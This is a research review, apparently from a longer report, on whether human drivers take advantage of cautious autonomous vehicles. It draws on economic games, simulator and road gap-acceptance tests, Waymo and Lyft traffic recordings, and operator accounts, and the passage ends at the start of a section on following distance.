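People can cooperate much more with a machine when they can exchange messages with it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner. Participants paired with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% with one exchange of messages beforehand. When both sides could chat before every round, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human. The study didn't test pairs of humans without chat, so it can't show whether silent players exploited the AI.

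The AI's behaviour may also have contributed. It usually started by cooperating, but if a participant defected, it retaliated for longer than humans did. A participant who exploited it therefore risked losing more in later rounds, whereas a driver who pushes in front of an always-yielding AV loses nothing the next time they meet one.

Whether a partner is labelled as human or AI may matter less in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, a 2026 study of anonymous groups, found that group behaviour predicted cooperation but partner labels did not. However, participants received only combined feedback on the group, while a driver at a merge deals with one particular car.

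### When automatic steering replaces taking turns

In the robot-car experiment by Shirado and colleagues, drivers could earn up to $1.50 per round by finishing quickly. Automatic steering cut one-sided yielding from 34.6% of rounds to 4.7%, while automatic braking alone raised it to 48.6%.

Automatic braking stopped each car once, which slowed the encounter and gave the drivers time to work out for themselves who should move aside. With automatic steering, drivers approached faster and mostly let the machine do the swerving.

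To take turns, one driver must give way and the other must then give way in a later round. Some pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which raised turn-taking from 5.3% to 24.7% of rounds under manual control and from 7.3% to 32.0% with automatic braking. With automatic steering, no pair took turns, with or without messages.

Payoffs explain only part of this. Combining automatic braking with automatic steering restored the reason to yield, and drivers who couldn't message each other gave way about as often as those with braking alone. But drivers with both systems took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering also weakens people's sense that they share a problem.

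People may remain less willing to give way even after the automation is removed. In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They knew about the change, but they didn't give way significantly more often afterwards. Another 15 pairs made the opposite switch and stopped giving way almost at once. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest recovery, but probably not one as large as the initial drop. If drivers respond similarly to AVs, a software update that makes the vehicles more assertive might take some time to change drivers' behavior.

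The drivers were not clearly worse off. Those with automatic steering finished 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned about 12 cents more per round than manual drivers. They even earned more than the manual pairs who took turns. Drivers were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them, but the loss of reciprocity did not slow traffic in this experiment.

### From games to roads

The American Trust experiments are good evidence that some people treat a machine worse than a human when both behave alike, but much weaker evidence of how many drivers would push in front of an AV. Players could gain at most 60 cents by exploiting a partner in the Trust game, and nobody could get hurt. In Karpus's version of Chicken, the worst outcome was earning nothing, and going paid more than yielding if the other side had less than a 60% chance of going too. In the earlier payoff table, where a crash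 carried a large penalty, that threshold was 1.8%. Drivers who fear a crash should therefore be much more cautious than these players.

Other features of the experiments may make them understate the problem. The AI was only as cooperative as people were, so participants had no particular reason to think it would always give way. Most of the games were one-shot, so players couldn't discover how much a partner would tolerate, as drivers can with a fleet of AVs.

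Who loses out may also matter. In the main games, the AI's points benefited nobody, whereas an AV may be carrying passengers. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to another person. But participants in the repeated Trust game still exploited an AI that earned money for an institution, so drivers may not have much sympathy for a distant owner. The experimenters also told participants what their partner was, while drivers have to notice for themselves that a car is automated.

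Shirado and colleagues' experiment is less like the case of the AV at the cones, because both drivers were people and they met ten times in a row. It doesn't show that people take more from a machine than from a person.

Virtual-reality driving comes closer to the real situation. In the 2023 interview, Karpus said that participants in his group's virtual-reality experiments slowed down more often for a human-driven car than for an empty automated one. He gave no figures, and the experiments didn't test automated cars with passengers. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared simulated AVs that always yielded, never yielded or responded to the other driver in familiar ways. Drivers had better experiences with the responsive one, which suggests that an AV need not always give way to be pleasant to drive near, although drivers can still take advantage of an AV they like.

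Simulated driving may also make people bolder. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 240 people play the head-on driving game with either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Without automatic steering or messages, pairs crashed in 18.7% of rounds in the virtual setting and 11.3% in the physical one. Even the physical setting posed no danger to the drivers, who were at home controlling cars small enough to fit in a hand.

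## Gap-acceptance tests on closed roads and in simulators

Gap-acceptance tests compare the gaps people accept when pulling out in front of an AV with those they accept in front of a human-driven car. Unlike economic games, the tests require drivers to judge speed and distance quickly, as they would in traffic. Researchers run them in a simulator or on a closed road to keep drivers safe.

Researchers estimate a critical gap from what drivers do. They may ask a driver to signal the last moment they would pull out in front of an approaching car. Or they may send a stream of traffic past with gaps of different lengths, record which ones the driver takes, and fit a curve to those choices. The estimate is the gap that, according to the curve, drivers would accept half the time. In a simpler version, researchers give every driver the same gap many times and count how often they take it.

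Estimates from different methods are hard to compare. Tests that rely on a driver's signal measure how many seconds away the approaching car is, while studies of traffic streams often use time headways. Comparisons are therefore useful only within a single study.

The test car also has to drive the same way whichever label it carries. If the "AV" braked earlier than the "human-driven" car, people might pull out because they saw it slowing, as they would with a human driver who braked early. If the driving is identical, a consistent difference must come from what people expect of AVs. But participants never find out whether a real AV would yield more readily, so these tests can miss exploitation that drivers learn from experience. They also can't easily separate exploitation from recalibration.

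### The Dutch road test

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 men in their own cars on a straight, quiet road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. One professional driver drove the test car, a Toyota Prius, throughout. To make the car look human-driven, he kept his hands in view at the top of the steering wheel. To make it look like an AV, he held the bottom of the wheel, and the car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side.

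After a practice run, each participant did three runs with the human-driven car and six with the apparent AV. He first waited beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand when he would no longer pull out in front of it. He did not pull out. Once the Prius passed, he followed it for about a kilometre at up to 60 km/h. It then slowed to 40 km/h, which prompted him to overtake and merge back in front.

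Participants had smaller critical gaps with the apparent AV than with the human-driven car (p = 0.001). The test statistic implies that at most three of the 18 had larger critical gaps with the apparent AV.

Before the last three AV runs, participants read a short text about the AV. About half read that it avoided risks and predicted other road users' behaviour accurately. The others read that it could not always detect its surroundings. In the first group, the average critical gap with the AV fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, a difference of nearly 14 metres at 40 km/h. In the second group, it barely changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds.

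Participants who had read the favourable text also merged back closer to the AV after overtaking it, 1.3 seconds ahead on average compared with 1.7 seconds in AV runs without any information. At 40 km/h, the difference is about 4 metres. Both averages come from AV runs, so the difference shows the effect of the information and not of the AV label. Soni and colleagues report that participants also merged back closer to the AV than to the human-driven car.

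The favourable text's effect on critical gaps is less certain than the label's. The two groups' critical gaps already differed by 2 seconds before they read anything, and a group that starts with unusually long gaps may move back towards the average whatever it reads. The researchers tested the change within each group but did not compare the two changes. The unfavourable text made no significant difference, perhaps because participants could see someone at the wheel and assumed he would take over if the AV failed.

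Car-following did not change overall. Half of the participants kept a longer headway behind the AV than behind the human-driven car, and half kept a shorter one. The satellite positioning was accurate only to about 4 metres, which is about a quarter of a second of headway at 60 km/h, so the test could have missed a small difference.

Soni and colleagues attribute this pattern to who is responsible for keeping a safe distance. A driver who follows or passes an AV controls the space between them, while one who pulls out or merges back in front depends on the AV, now behind, to keep its distance. This fits the payoff argument that drivers take more advantage when they can rely on the other side to prevent a crash.

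Greater trust in the AV doesn't fully explain the smaller gaps. Participants rated their trust in the two cars almost equally, although those who trusted the AV more tended to accept smaller gaps in front of it. The sample was unusual, since 12 of the 18 participants worked in science, technology or engineering. The critical gaps were also measured by having participants lower a hand, which carries no risk. Participants actually drove the overtaking manoeuvres, so that result is more convincing in that respect.

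### Experiments that found no clear difference

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports a simulator experiment in which 30 people followed a slow car on a two-lane road and had to decide whether to overtake before an oncoming car reached them. A computer controlled the oncoming car throughout, but in one session an experimenter sat at a disconnected simulator and pretended to drive it.

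Over 3,438 decisions, participants were about as likely to overtake when they thought the oncoming car was an AV as when they thought a human was driving it. The estimates are compatible with anything from 30% lower to 12% higher odds of overtaking when participants thought they faced an AV. A large average increase is therefore unlikely, although individuals differed considerably.

However, overtaking into oncoming traffic may be a poor test of whether drivers exploit cautious vehicles. A driver who misjudges the gap risks a head-on crash, which the other car may not be able to prevent by braking. The oncoming car was also at least 240 metres away when it appeared. In some trials it braked for two seconds, but this had no detectable effect, perhaps because participants could not see the braking at that distance.

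TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) used a task more like pulling out in front of the Prius. TRL told the 60 participants that AVs avoid risk and obey traffic laws. In a simulator, they then had to cross a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h), with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds.

Participants nevertheless accepted similar gaps in front of AVs and human-driven cars. They didn't seek out AVs either. AVs were 18% of the cars that participants pulled out in front of when they made up 20% of the traffic, and 82% when they made up 80%.

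Participants accepted slightly smaller gaps when AVs made up more of the traffic, averaging 4.42 seconds at 80% AVs and 4.62 seconds at 20% (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because TRL made many comparisons and would expect a few to reach p = 0.04 by chance.

In a second task, participants had to overtake a slow car on a dual carriageway. They could pull out in front of a car approaching in the other lane or wait for it to pass. They pulled out in 15% of drives when that car was an AV and 7.5% when it was human-driven. But they pulled out only 45 times in total, and four people accounted for nearly half of those, so TRL did not test the difference statistically. One of the four pulled out in front of the AV every time and never in front of the human-driven car. He said AVs "seemed easier to pull out in front of", although both kinds of car slowed down in the same way.

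In Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don't 'bully' autonomous vehicles* (2017), Nick Reed of TRL suggested that people find AVs hard to recognise or don't yet understand how they behave. The second explanation fits the results better, because most participants said the AVs were easy to identify, and they accepted similar gaps whether or not the roof sensors were conspicuous. The participants were also fairly patient, with an average age of 48, and some said they would pull out in front of an AV if they were in a hurry.

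### Drivers in a hurry

Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, tested how hurry affected 17 drivers in a simulator. At each junction, participants waited at a stop sign while traffic passed with only one usable gap. The car behind that gap, either an AV or human-driven, would have to brake if they took it. The researchers had told participants that AVs were programmed defensively to avoid collisions.

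| | Took the gap in front of an AV | Took the gap in front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| Time limit, with a cash reward for meeting it | 89.0% | 69.4% |

Participants under a time limit took the gap in front of AVs much more often (p = 0.002). Without a time limit, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Taking the gap is closer to exploitation than a hand signal is, because participants took the right of way from a car that then had to brake. But they may have done so partly because they thought an AV would brake more reliably.

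The payoff table helps to explain why hurry matters. If a driver loses 6 instead of 2 by giving way, the threshold rises from 1.8% to 5.5%, so the driver will accept a greater risk that the other car won't yield. This applies to both kinds of car, so the larger increase observed with AVs suggests that participants also thought AVs more likely to give way. However, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because it was calculated as if the 168 decisions by 17 people were independent.

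In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022) gave drivers a similar briefing and also told them that AVs braked faster than people. They analysed data from 12 drivers, who made about 1,200 left turns across oncoming traffic and earned a bonus for each set of ten junctions they finished on time. This time, the gap that drivers accepted in half of cases was almost the same, at 3.09 seconds in front of AVs and 3.08 seconds in front of human-driven cars.

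Participants chose more consistently with AVs than with human-driven cars. The fitted acceptance rate rises from 5% to 95% as the gap lengthens by 0.65 seconds for AVs and by 4.17 seconds for human-driven cars, which Unni and colleagues interpret as greater certainty about AVs. The curves also imply that participants took about 31% of 2.5-second gaps in front of human-driven cars but fewer than 1% in front of AVs. At 4 seconds, they took 79% in front of human-driven cars and nearly 100% in front of AVs. If the curves are right, participants were more careful with AVs when gaps were short, the opposite of what we would expect if they were exploiting AVs' caution. But only 15% of the cars were AVs and the test included few gaps of 3 to 6 seconds, so the shape of the AV curve is uncertain.

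Seven of the 12 participants said they preferred to turn in front of AVs, which they could do without accepting shorter gaps. The researchers could also predict from brain activity, with 67% accuracy, which kind of car a participant was turning in front of. But the AVs were always yellow and had no visible driver, so the brain activity may partly reflect the cars' appearance.

The results may differ because drivers who refused a gap in Trende and colleagues' experiment had to wait for all the remaining traffic, whereas those in the later experiment could expect a longer gap within a few cars. Hurry may therefore encourage exploitation mainly when drivers think they won't get another chance soon, though neither experiment tested this.

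### How the AV drives

In all of these experiments, the AV drove like the human-driven car. Reddy (2025) also varied the AV's driving style in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. Drivers in a simulator joined a main road at a T-junction. Some AVs on that road drove more defensively than others, and only some were recognisable as AVs.

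When drivers could not recognise the AVs, they tended to copy the AVs' driving style, with smaller critical gaps when the AVs were less defensive. When drivers could recognise the AVs, they instead had smaller critical gaps in front of defensive AVs and larger ones in front of less defensive AVs.

Drivers left more room for a less defensive AV, which suggests that they give a recognisable AV more room if they have seen it drive assertively. Reddy links the pattern to trust. If that is the explanation, drivers may be recalibrating their trust in the AV.

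Other drivers may wait longer because of that room. Reddy used the results in a traffic simulation in which up to 75% of vehicles were AVs. With less defensive AVs, the average delay on the side road was up to 75% higher when the simulation included drivers' reactions. But when there were many AVs, side-road drivers waited longer if the AVs were more defensive, so making AVs more cautious would not necessarily have shortened their waits.

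The thesis also complicates the explanation that drivers take advantage of an AV only when it is responsible for keeping its distance. In another simulator experiment, Reddy found that drivers followed more closely and left less space when stopped if the car ahead looked like an AV. Soni and colleagues also cite a field test with ten drivers in China, in which those who believed in AVs followed them more closely and sceptics stayed further back. Reddy concludes that the effect is stronger when drivers are in front of an AV but also occurs when they are behind one.

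### Does it depend on what drivers have heard?

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that people may treat AVs differently only when researchers have told them how AVs behave. They point out that Soni's and Trende's participants received such information, while three studies that gave none found no difference. But two of those three were about pedestrians. In the third, Reddy's work at T-junctions, recognisable AVs had opposite effects depending on how they drove, and these could cancel out in an overall average.

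Soni's results also count against the proposal. Participants had smaller critical gaps with the AV before they read anything about its behaviour, when they knew only how to recognise it.

The evidence for this earlier difference is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The test statistic is 5.23, but a comparison of 18 pairs can produce at most about 3.7, so the researchers must have counted repeated runs by the same driver as separate pairs. The overall comparison between the AV and the human-driven car doesn't have this problem, but it includes runs made after participants had read the texts. The label alone probably made a difference.

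The TRL study and Unni's experiment also challenge the proposal. In both, the researchers told all participants that AVs were cautious, yet participants did not accept smaller gaps in front of AVs on average. Information about AVs therefore isn't enough to produce the effect and doesn't seem necessary for it, although it may strengthen it.

The proposal is more plausible if broadened to say that the effect depends on what drivers believe about AVs, whatever the source. Soni's participants, many of them engineers or scientists, may have arrived with firm ideas about AVs. Some of TRL's participants said they knew little about AVs, and a single information sheet may not have changed that. If so, the effect could grow as people encounter AVs in traffic and learn how they drive. Recordings from public roads are better suited to testing this.

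| Study | Design and sample | What drivers knew about AVs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues | Road test, 18 drivers | How to recognise one; how it behaves only before the last three AV runs | Smaller critical gaps with the AV, probably even before the information |
| Mohammad and colleagues | Simulator, overtaking towards an oncoming car, 30 drivers | Which session had the AV, but not how it behaves | No clear difference |
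| TRL | Simulator, crossing traffic and overtaking, 60 drivers | AVs avoid risk and obey the law | No clear difference when crossing; too few cases to test when overtaking |
| Trende and colleagues | Simulator, one usable gap per junction, 17 drivers | AVs drive defensively | Took more gaps in front of AVs, but only under time pressure |
| Unni and colleagues | Simulator, left turns under time pressure, 12 drivers | AVs drive defensively and brake faster | Same average gap, more consistent choices with AVs |
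| Reddy | Simulator, T-junction with AVs of different driving styles | No information on how AVs behave | Smaller critical gaps in front of recognisable AVs that drove more defensively |

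## What recordings and operators show on public roads

AVs constantly record the position and speed of the cars around them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and Lyft, a ride-hailing company that once developed its own AVs, have released some of these recordings to researchers. The human drivers in the recordings were making real journeys, could have crashed, and didn't know anyone would study their driving. However, the researchers didn't control what the AVs did or which drivers they met.

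### Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* notes that few studies look at how AVs affect the way people change lanes. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) directly compared cut-ins in front of AVs and human-driven cars, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short clips. They kept 25,906 clips in which the AV held a speed of at least 18 km/h for five seconds. Their software found 706 cut-ins in front of the AV and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars within 75 metres of it. As each car cutting in crossed into the lane, they measured the gap between it and the car behind.

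| | In front of the AV | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the car behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| All gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

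A difference of 2 metres is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the two sets of gaps overlap a great deal. With one cut-in picked at random from each group, the gap in front of the AV would be shorter about 57% of the time. The difference remains when the cars behind have similar speeds. At 50 km/h, the matched medians are about 0.54 and 0.67 seconds.

Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the AV. If drivers were simply bolder with AVs, these gaps should have been more common too. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking prevents them. But they measured the gap as the car entered the lane, so braking could explain the result only if the AV started making room before then.

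Alhuraish and colleagues found 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human-driven cars as in front of AVs. They suggest that the AV's longer following distance gave drivers fewer opportunities, but a longer distance should give them more. A more likely reason is that each clip contains one Waymo AV and usually several human-driven cars. If there were on average more than 4.5 human-driven cars per clip that somebody could have cut in on, drivers cut in on each AV more often than on each human-driven car. The paper doesn't give that number, so we can't tell from the counts whether drivers cut in on AVs more often.

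### Which car was faster

Alhuraish and colleagues could calculate a time to collision, which requires a shrinking gap, for only 61 of the 706 cut-ins in front of the AV. In the other 91.4%, the gap was steady or growing. This contradicts their claim that drivers approached the AV at a higher closing speed, which they take as a sign of exploitation because it implies that drivers expected the AV to make room.

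In most cases, then, the car cutting in was already ahead of the AV and pulling away from it. The median speed difference in the table also shows that the car cutting in was faster. One passage in the paper describes the AV as equally fast or faster in these cases, but a faster AV would have been closing the gap.

A driver who is pulling away needs less room. With a speed advantage of 6.9 km/h, the gap grows by 1.9 metres every second, compared with 1.1 metres at 3.8 km/h. If speeds stayed constant, a 7.58-metre gap growing at the faster rate would become larger than a 9.57-metre gap growing at the slower rate after about 2.3 seconds. This is only a rough illustration, because the median gap and the median speed advantage may come from different cut-ins. Still, some of the 2-metre difference could come from drivers who were passing the AV more quickly and so could pull in sooner. Alhuraish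 and colleagues matched cut-ins on the speed of the car behind, which doesn't rule this out.

The paper also presents one cut-in that it calls representative. The driver braked while merging, the gap shrank from 12 metres to 5, and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds. The manoeuvre was dangerous but unusual in this sample, because the AV was already closing on the car when the car entered the lane.

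The gap measurements are also inconsistent. In front of the AV, the smallest gap during each lane change has a median of 12.10 metres, but the gap on entering the lane has a median of 7.58 metres. The smallest gap in a lane change can't be larger than the gap at one moment within it, so the researchers must have measured the two over different periods or in different ways. The data for human-driven cars have the same problem, so it may not bias the comparison, but it makes the exact figures less trustworthy.

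### Other explanations for the difference

The two groups of cut-ins probably happened in different traffic. The AV had to keep moving at 18 km/h for a clip to qualify, but the human-driven cars around it didn't, so some of them may have been queuing or about to turn. Cut-ins in front of the AV also tended to happen at higher speeds. Matching on speed helps, but two cars doing 50 km/h are in different situations if one is on an open road and the other is in dense traffic. The paper calls its clips highway scenarios, though they include ordinary main roads. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that only 3.5% of clips in another collection of Waymo recordings came from freeways.

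The AV also left more room in front of it. Curves that Hu and colleagues fitted to time headways imply medians of about 3.5 seconds for Waymo's AVs and 2.7 seconds for human drivers, a difference of about 10 metres at 45 km/h. A driver can pull into a long space at speed, just past the AV's front bumper, and keep pulling away, whereas in a shorter space she would have to slow down for the car ahead. The extra room may also explain why so few drivers ended up within 5 metres of the AV. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this room from drivers' intentions.

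The sensors' position on the AV is another possible cause. When a car cuts in front of the AV, only that car's position is uncertain. When one human-driven car cuts in front of another, the AV has to estimate both positions, sometimes from far away and with one car partly hiding the other. Alhuraish and colleagues also measured distances along the AV's direction of travel, which on a bend may not match the direction of a lane 75 metres away. Errors like these would produce more very short gaps and more long ones in front of human-driven cars, as in the table. Large errors could also raise the median, because the software accepted gaps of up to about 20 metres.

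Waymo has also processed the recordings. Its software smooths each car's path using both earlier and later frames, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025). This reduces noise but can also hide sudden braking and hesitation. Waymo has not published the size of the remaining errors.

The recordings are also old. Zhang and colleagues point out that Waymo has added no new driving to the collection since releasing it in 2021, so a 2026 paper describes AVs from before 2021. In most of the cities covered, Waymo was still testing with a safety driver at the wheel. Other drivers who saw that person may have assumed a human was driving, and few would have had much experience of AVs. If people learn to exploit AVs over time, these recordings could understate how much they do it now.

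But the AVs have also changed. Zhang and colleagues filmed robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023. When queues set off from traffic lights, the robotaxis crossed the stop line about 2 seconds after the car ahead, which was quicker than any AV in the public recordings. The team observed only seven such starts, and the roads and measuring methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of new software. Still, the difference makes it risky to apply the cut-in figures to today's robotaxis.

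The study is moderate evidence that drivers left less room when cutting in front of these AVs, but weak evidence that they did so because the cars were AVs.

### Separating exploitation from recalibration

Even if other drivers' expectations of AVs caused the whole difference, the recordings couldn't show which expectations mattered, because exploitation and recalibration can produce the same gaps and speeds. Alhuraish and colleagues accept that both explanations are possible and that they can't observe intent. In many of the cut-ins, the AV may also have had no claim to the place the driver took.

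A known change in an AV's driving policy would make a better test. If an operator made its AVs give way less often when it was their turn to go, but left their brakes, sensors and appearance alone, the drivers who started leaving more room should mainly be those who had relied on the AVs to give way.

Researchers would need to measure gaps in front of human-driven cars on the same roads, to allow for changes in traffic or weather. If the median gap in front of the AV rose from 7.5 to 8.8 metres over a few months, while the gap in front of human-driven cars stayed at 9.3 metres, about 70% of the original difference would have disappeared when the AV stopped deferring. It would help if the operator changed the policy in one city first while keeping the old one in another.

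The researchers should also concentrate on merges and junctions where it is clearly the AV's turn to go, and count the drivers who wait as well as those who go first. Otherwise they could mistake a change in the number of openings for a change in drivers' behaviour. A firmer AV will probably also follow the car ahead more closely, so they would have to compare cut-ins made into gaps of similar size.

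Reddy's simulator results suggest that drivers may trust a firmer AV less to brake for them, and they may leave it more room for that reason. A separate test could show how much trust in braking matters by improving the AV's brakes and telling drivers about it, without making the AV any firmer.

Researchers can't tell from the public recordings which software each AV was running, so they can't compare more and less assertive versions. For *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2022) didn't know whether Waymo had updated its software while collecting the data. Waymo has since made its cars more assertive, so its own records might allow a before-and-after comparison.

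### Drivers behind AVs

Most studies of recordings from public roads are about drivers following an AV. These drivers don't take the AV's place in traffic, so the studies provide little evidence of exploitation, but they can show whether people accept smaller margins near AVs.

Studies conflict even when they use recordings from the same company. Hu and colleagues compared 274 cases of a person following a Waymo AV with 1,032 of a person following a human-driven car. They generally found no significant difference, except that drivers stopped closer behind the AV. But *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* (Wen, Jian and He, 2023) found significant differences when fitting the same standard formula for how drivers speed up and slow down. That study covered highway driving, whereas Hu and colleagues' clips came mostly from city streets.

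Speed may explain some of the disagreement. In Huang and colleagues' highway data, drivers followed AVs more closely than human-driven cars below 42 km/h and left more distance above 103 km/h, with no significant difference in between. Drivers also left 0.78 metres more space to the side when they passed an AV, though this comes from only 63 passes in total. People may therefore be bolder around AVs at low speeds and warier at high speeds, which would fit the payoff argument, since a mistake does more harm when traffic is moving fast.

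Two papers give conflicting accounts of what appears to be the same 2022 study by Wen and others. Both report that drivers followed Waymo's AVs at shorter headways, but Alhuraish and colleagues say the study found less steady driving, while Sun, Huang and He (2024), in *Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic*, say it found steadier driving.

Lyft's recordings provide a much larger sample. Twenty AVs collected them on fixed routes in Palo Alto, California, between October 2019 and March 2020. *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaned version of the noisy raw data for studying how people follow other cars. Sun and colleagues used this version to compare 19,754 cases of a person following an AV with 22,840 of a person following a human-driven car. They sorted the drivers into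 four styles, such as aggressive or conservative at low speed. In all four, the minimum time to collision was shorter behind an AV.

Sun and colleagues leave open whether people drive differently because the car ahead is an AV or just because of the way it speeds up and slows down. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* combined Lyft's data with NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings, and found shorter and less varied headways behind AVs. It adjusted for data source, road type, lane and time of day. But NGSIM predates modern AVs, so it has no data on how drivers follow them.

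*Beyond behavioural change* used Lyft's data to test whether headways could be shorter behind AVs without any change in drivers' attitudes. It examined three possible causes:

- The recordings may have caught people following AVs and human-driven cars in different driving conditions.
- AVs may vary their driving less than people do.
- AVs may have a different typical driving style, which affects the cars behind.

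All three contributed to the shorter headways, and according to the study, steady, uniform driving is important for keeping them reliably short. A driver can follow a steady car more closely without knowing that it is an AV. The same could be true of cut-ins, because the gap in front of a car that holds its speed is easier to judge.

Close following also makes it harder for the driver behind an AV to stop when a cut-in forces the AV to brake. Sun and colleagues cite analyses of crash reports that found that most crashes involving AVs were rear-end collisions, and that other drivers rear-ended AVs more often than they rear-ended human-driven cars.

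### When an AV seems to offer its place

Video can capture gestures and hesitations that tables of speeds and gaps omit. In "The Halting Problem" (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023).

Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes a family of four waiting to cross an American residential street where there was no pedestrian crossing. An AV slowed as it approached, and the parents waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family started to cross, the AV moved off and they had to jump back.

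The family tried to let the AV go first and stepped out only after it appeared to have given way, so they weren't exploiting it. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that road users combine different movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and express preferences. An AV that stops because its software is uncertain can therefore appear to be letting others go first.

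This suggests another explanation for the queue at the roadworks. A driver who sees the AV waiting at the cones may think it is letting her through. If she would also go ahead of a human driver who seemed to be giving way, she isn't exploiting the AV, even though it loses its turn. Clearer movements might then solve much of the problem without making the AV more forceful. If the AV crept forward steadily when taking its turn, drivers who had misread it would be more likely to wait, but those exploiting it might still push in.

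In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng, 2026), one passenger said that while a robotaxi hesitates, another vehicle might cut in and stop it from moving forward at all. A second passenger said that robotaxis don't use everyday signals such as flashing their headlights in thanks.

These examples show how an AV can lose its turn, but not how often it does. People are more likely to post a video when a car does something odd, and a participant's remark describes only what may happen. The Copenhagen summary also doesn't compare AVs with human drivers, who can hesitate and misread one another too.

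### What operators have reported

In 2019, Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving division, said the company's cameras had recorded people bullying its cars. He said drivers felt they could be more aggressive "because we won't take a position on it ...". AfroTech, which took the quotation from The Telegraph, lists rude gestures, tailgating and challenging the cars to brake as examples.

Meyhofer's explanation is close to the definition of exploitation, because he thought people were acting on what they expected the cars to allow. His remarks are some evidence, since Uber had footage of many encounters, but he gave no figures and didn't compare this with how people treated human drivers on the same roads. The behaviours AfroTech lists aren't clear cases of exploitation either. A rude gesture gains the driver nothing, and a driver who follows too closely may do so with every car. Challenging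 a car to brake tests it, and may or may not gain the driver a place in traffic.

Cutting in is a separate problem from attacks on AVs, because a driver who takes an AV's turn wants to get ahead, while somebody who slashes its tyres wants to damage it. AfroTech mentions a man in Arizona who pulled a gun on a Waymo car in 2018, a threat that a more assertive driving policy would not have prevented.

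Deliberate obstruction is harder to classify. A person who stands in front of an AV relies on its caution, as a driver who pushes in does, but wants to hold it up and may not be trying to go anywhere. The AV can't safely respond by insisting on its turn. If an operator counted gestures, vandalism, obstruction and cut-ins together as bullying, the total would be little help in deciding whether its cars should be firmer at merges.

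An operator could provide much better evidence from its own records. It could publish how often other drivers took an AV's turn, as a share of all the turns the AV had a claim to, along with the same figure for human-driven cars at the same places. It would also need to publish when it changed its driving policy and how much room its cars left. An operator might hesitate to publish this, because if the records showed that its cars nearly always give way, drivers would learn that they can push in.

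## How safe-distance rules set the room that others can take

A driver can only cut in where there is room, so the long gaps Waymo's AVs left may explain part of the difference in the recordings. Developers can set this gap with a safe-distance rule, a formula based on assumptions about reaction time and braking. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

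Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on the premise that no car can rule out every crash. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by other cars can't escape if they steer into it, and it could avoid that position only by staying parked. People therefore make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might drive. RSS turns these assumptions into numbers, so that a car following the RSS rules should never cause a crash, although other cars may still hit it.

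RSS has five rules. A car must not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others haven't given it. It must also be careful where it can't see well, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted AVs to be useful in traffic. They argue that an AV would block the road if it changed lanes only when no one behind had to adjust, so RSS lets it move in front of a driver who has enough room to brake. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and notes that the point at which assertive driving becomes aggressive depends on what a society accepts.

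### The following distance

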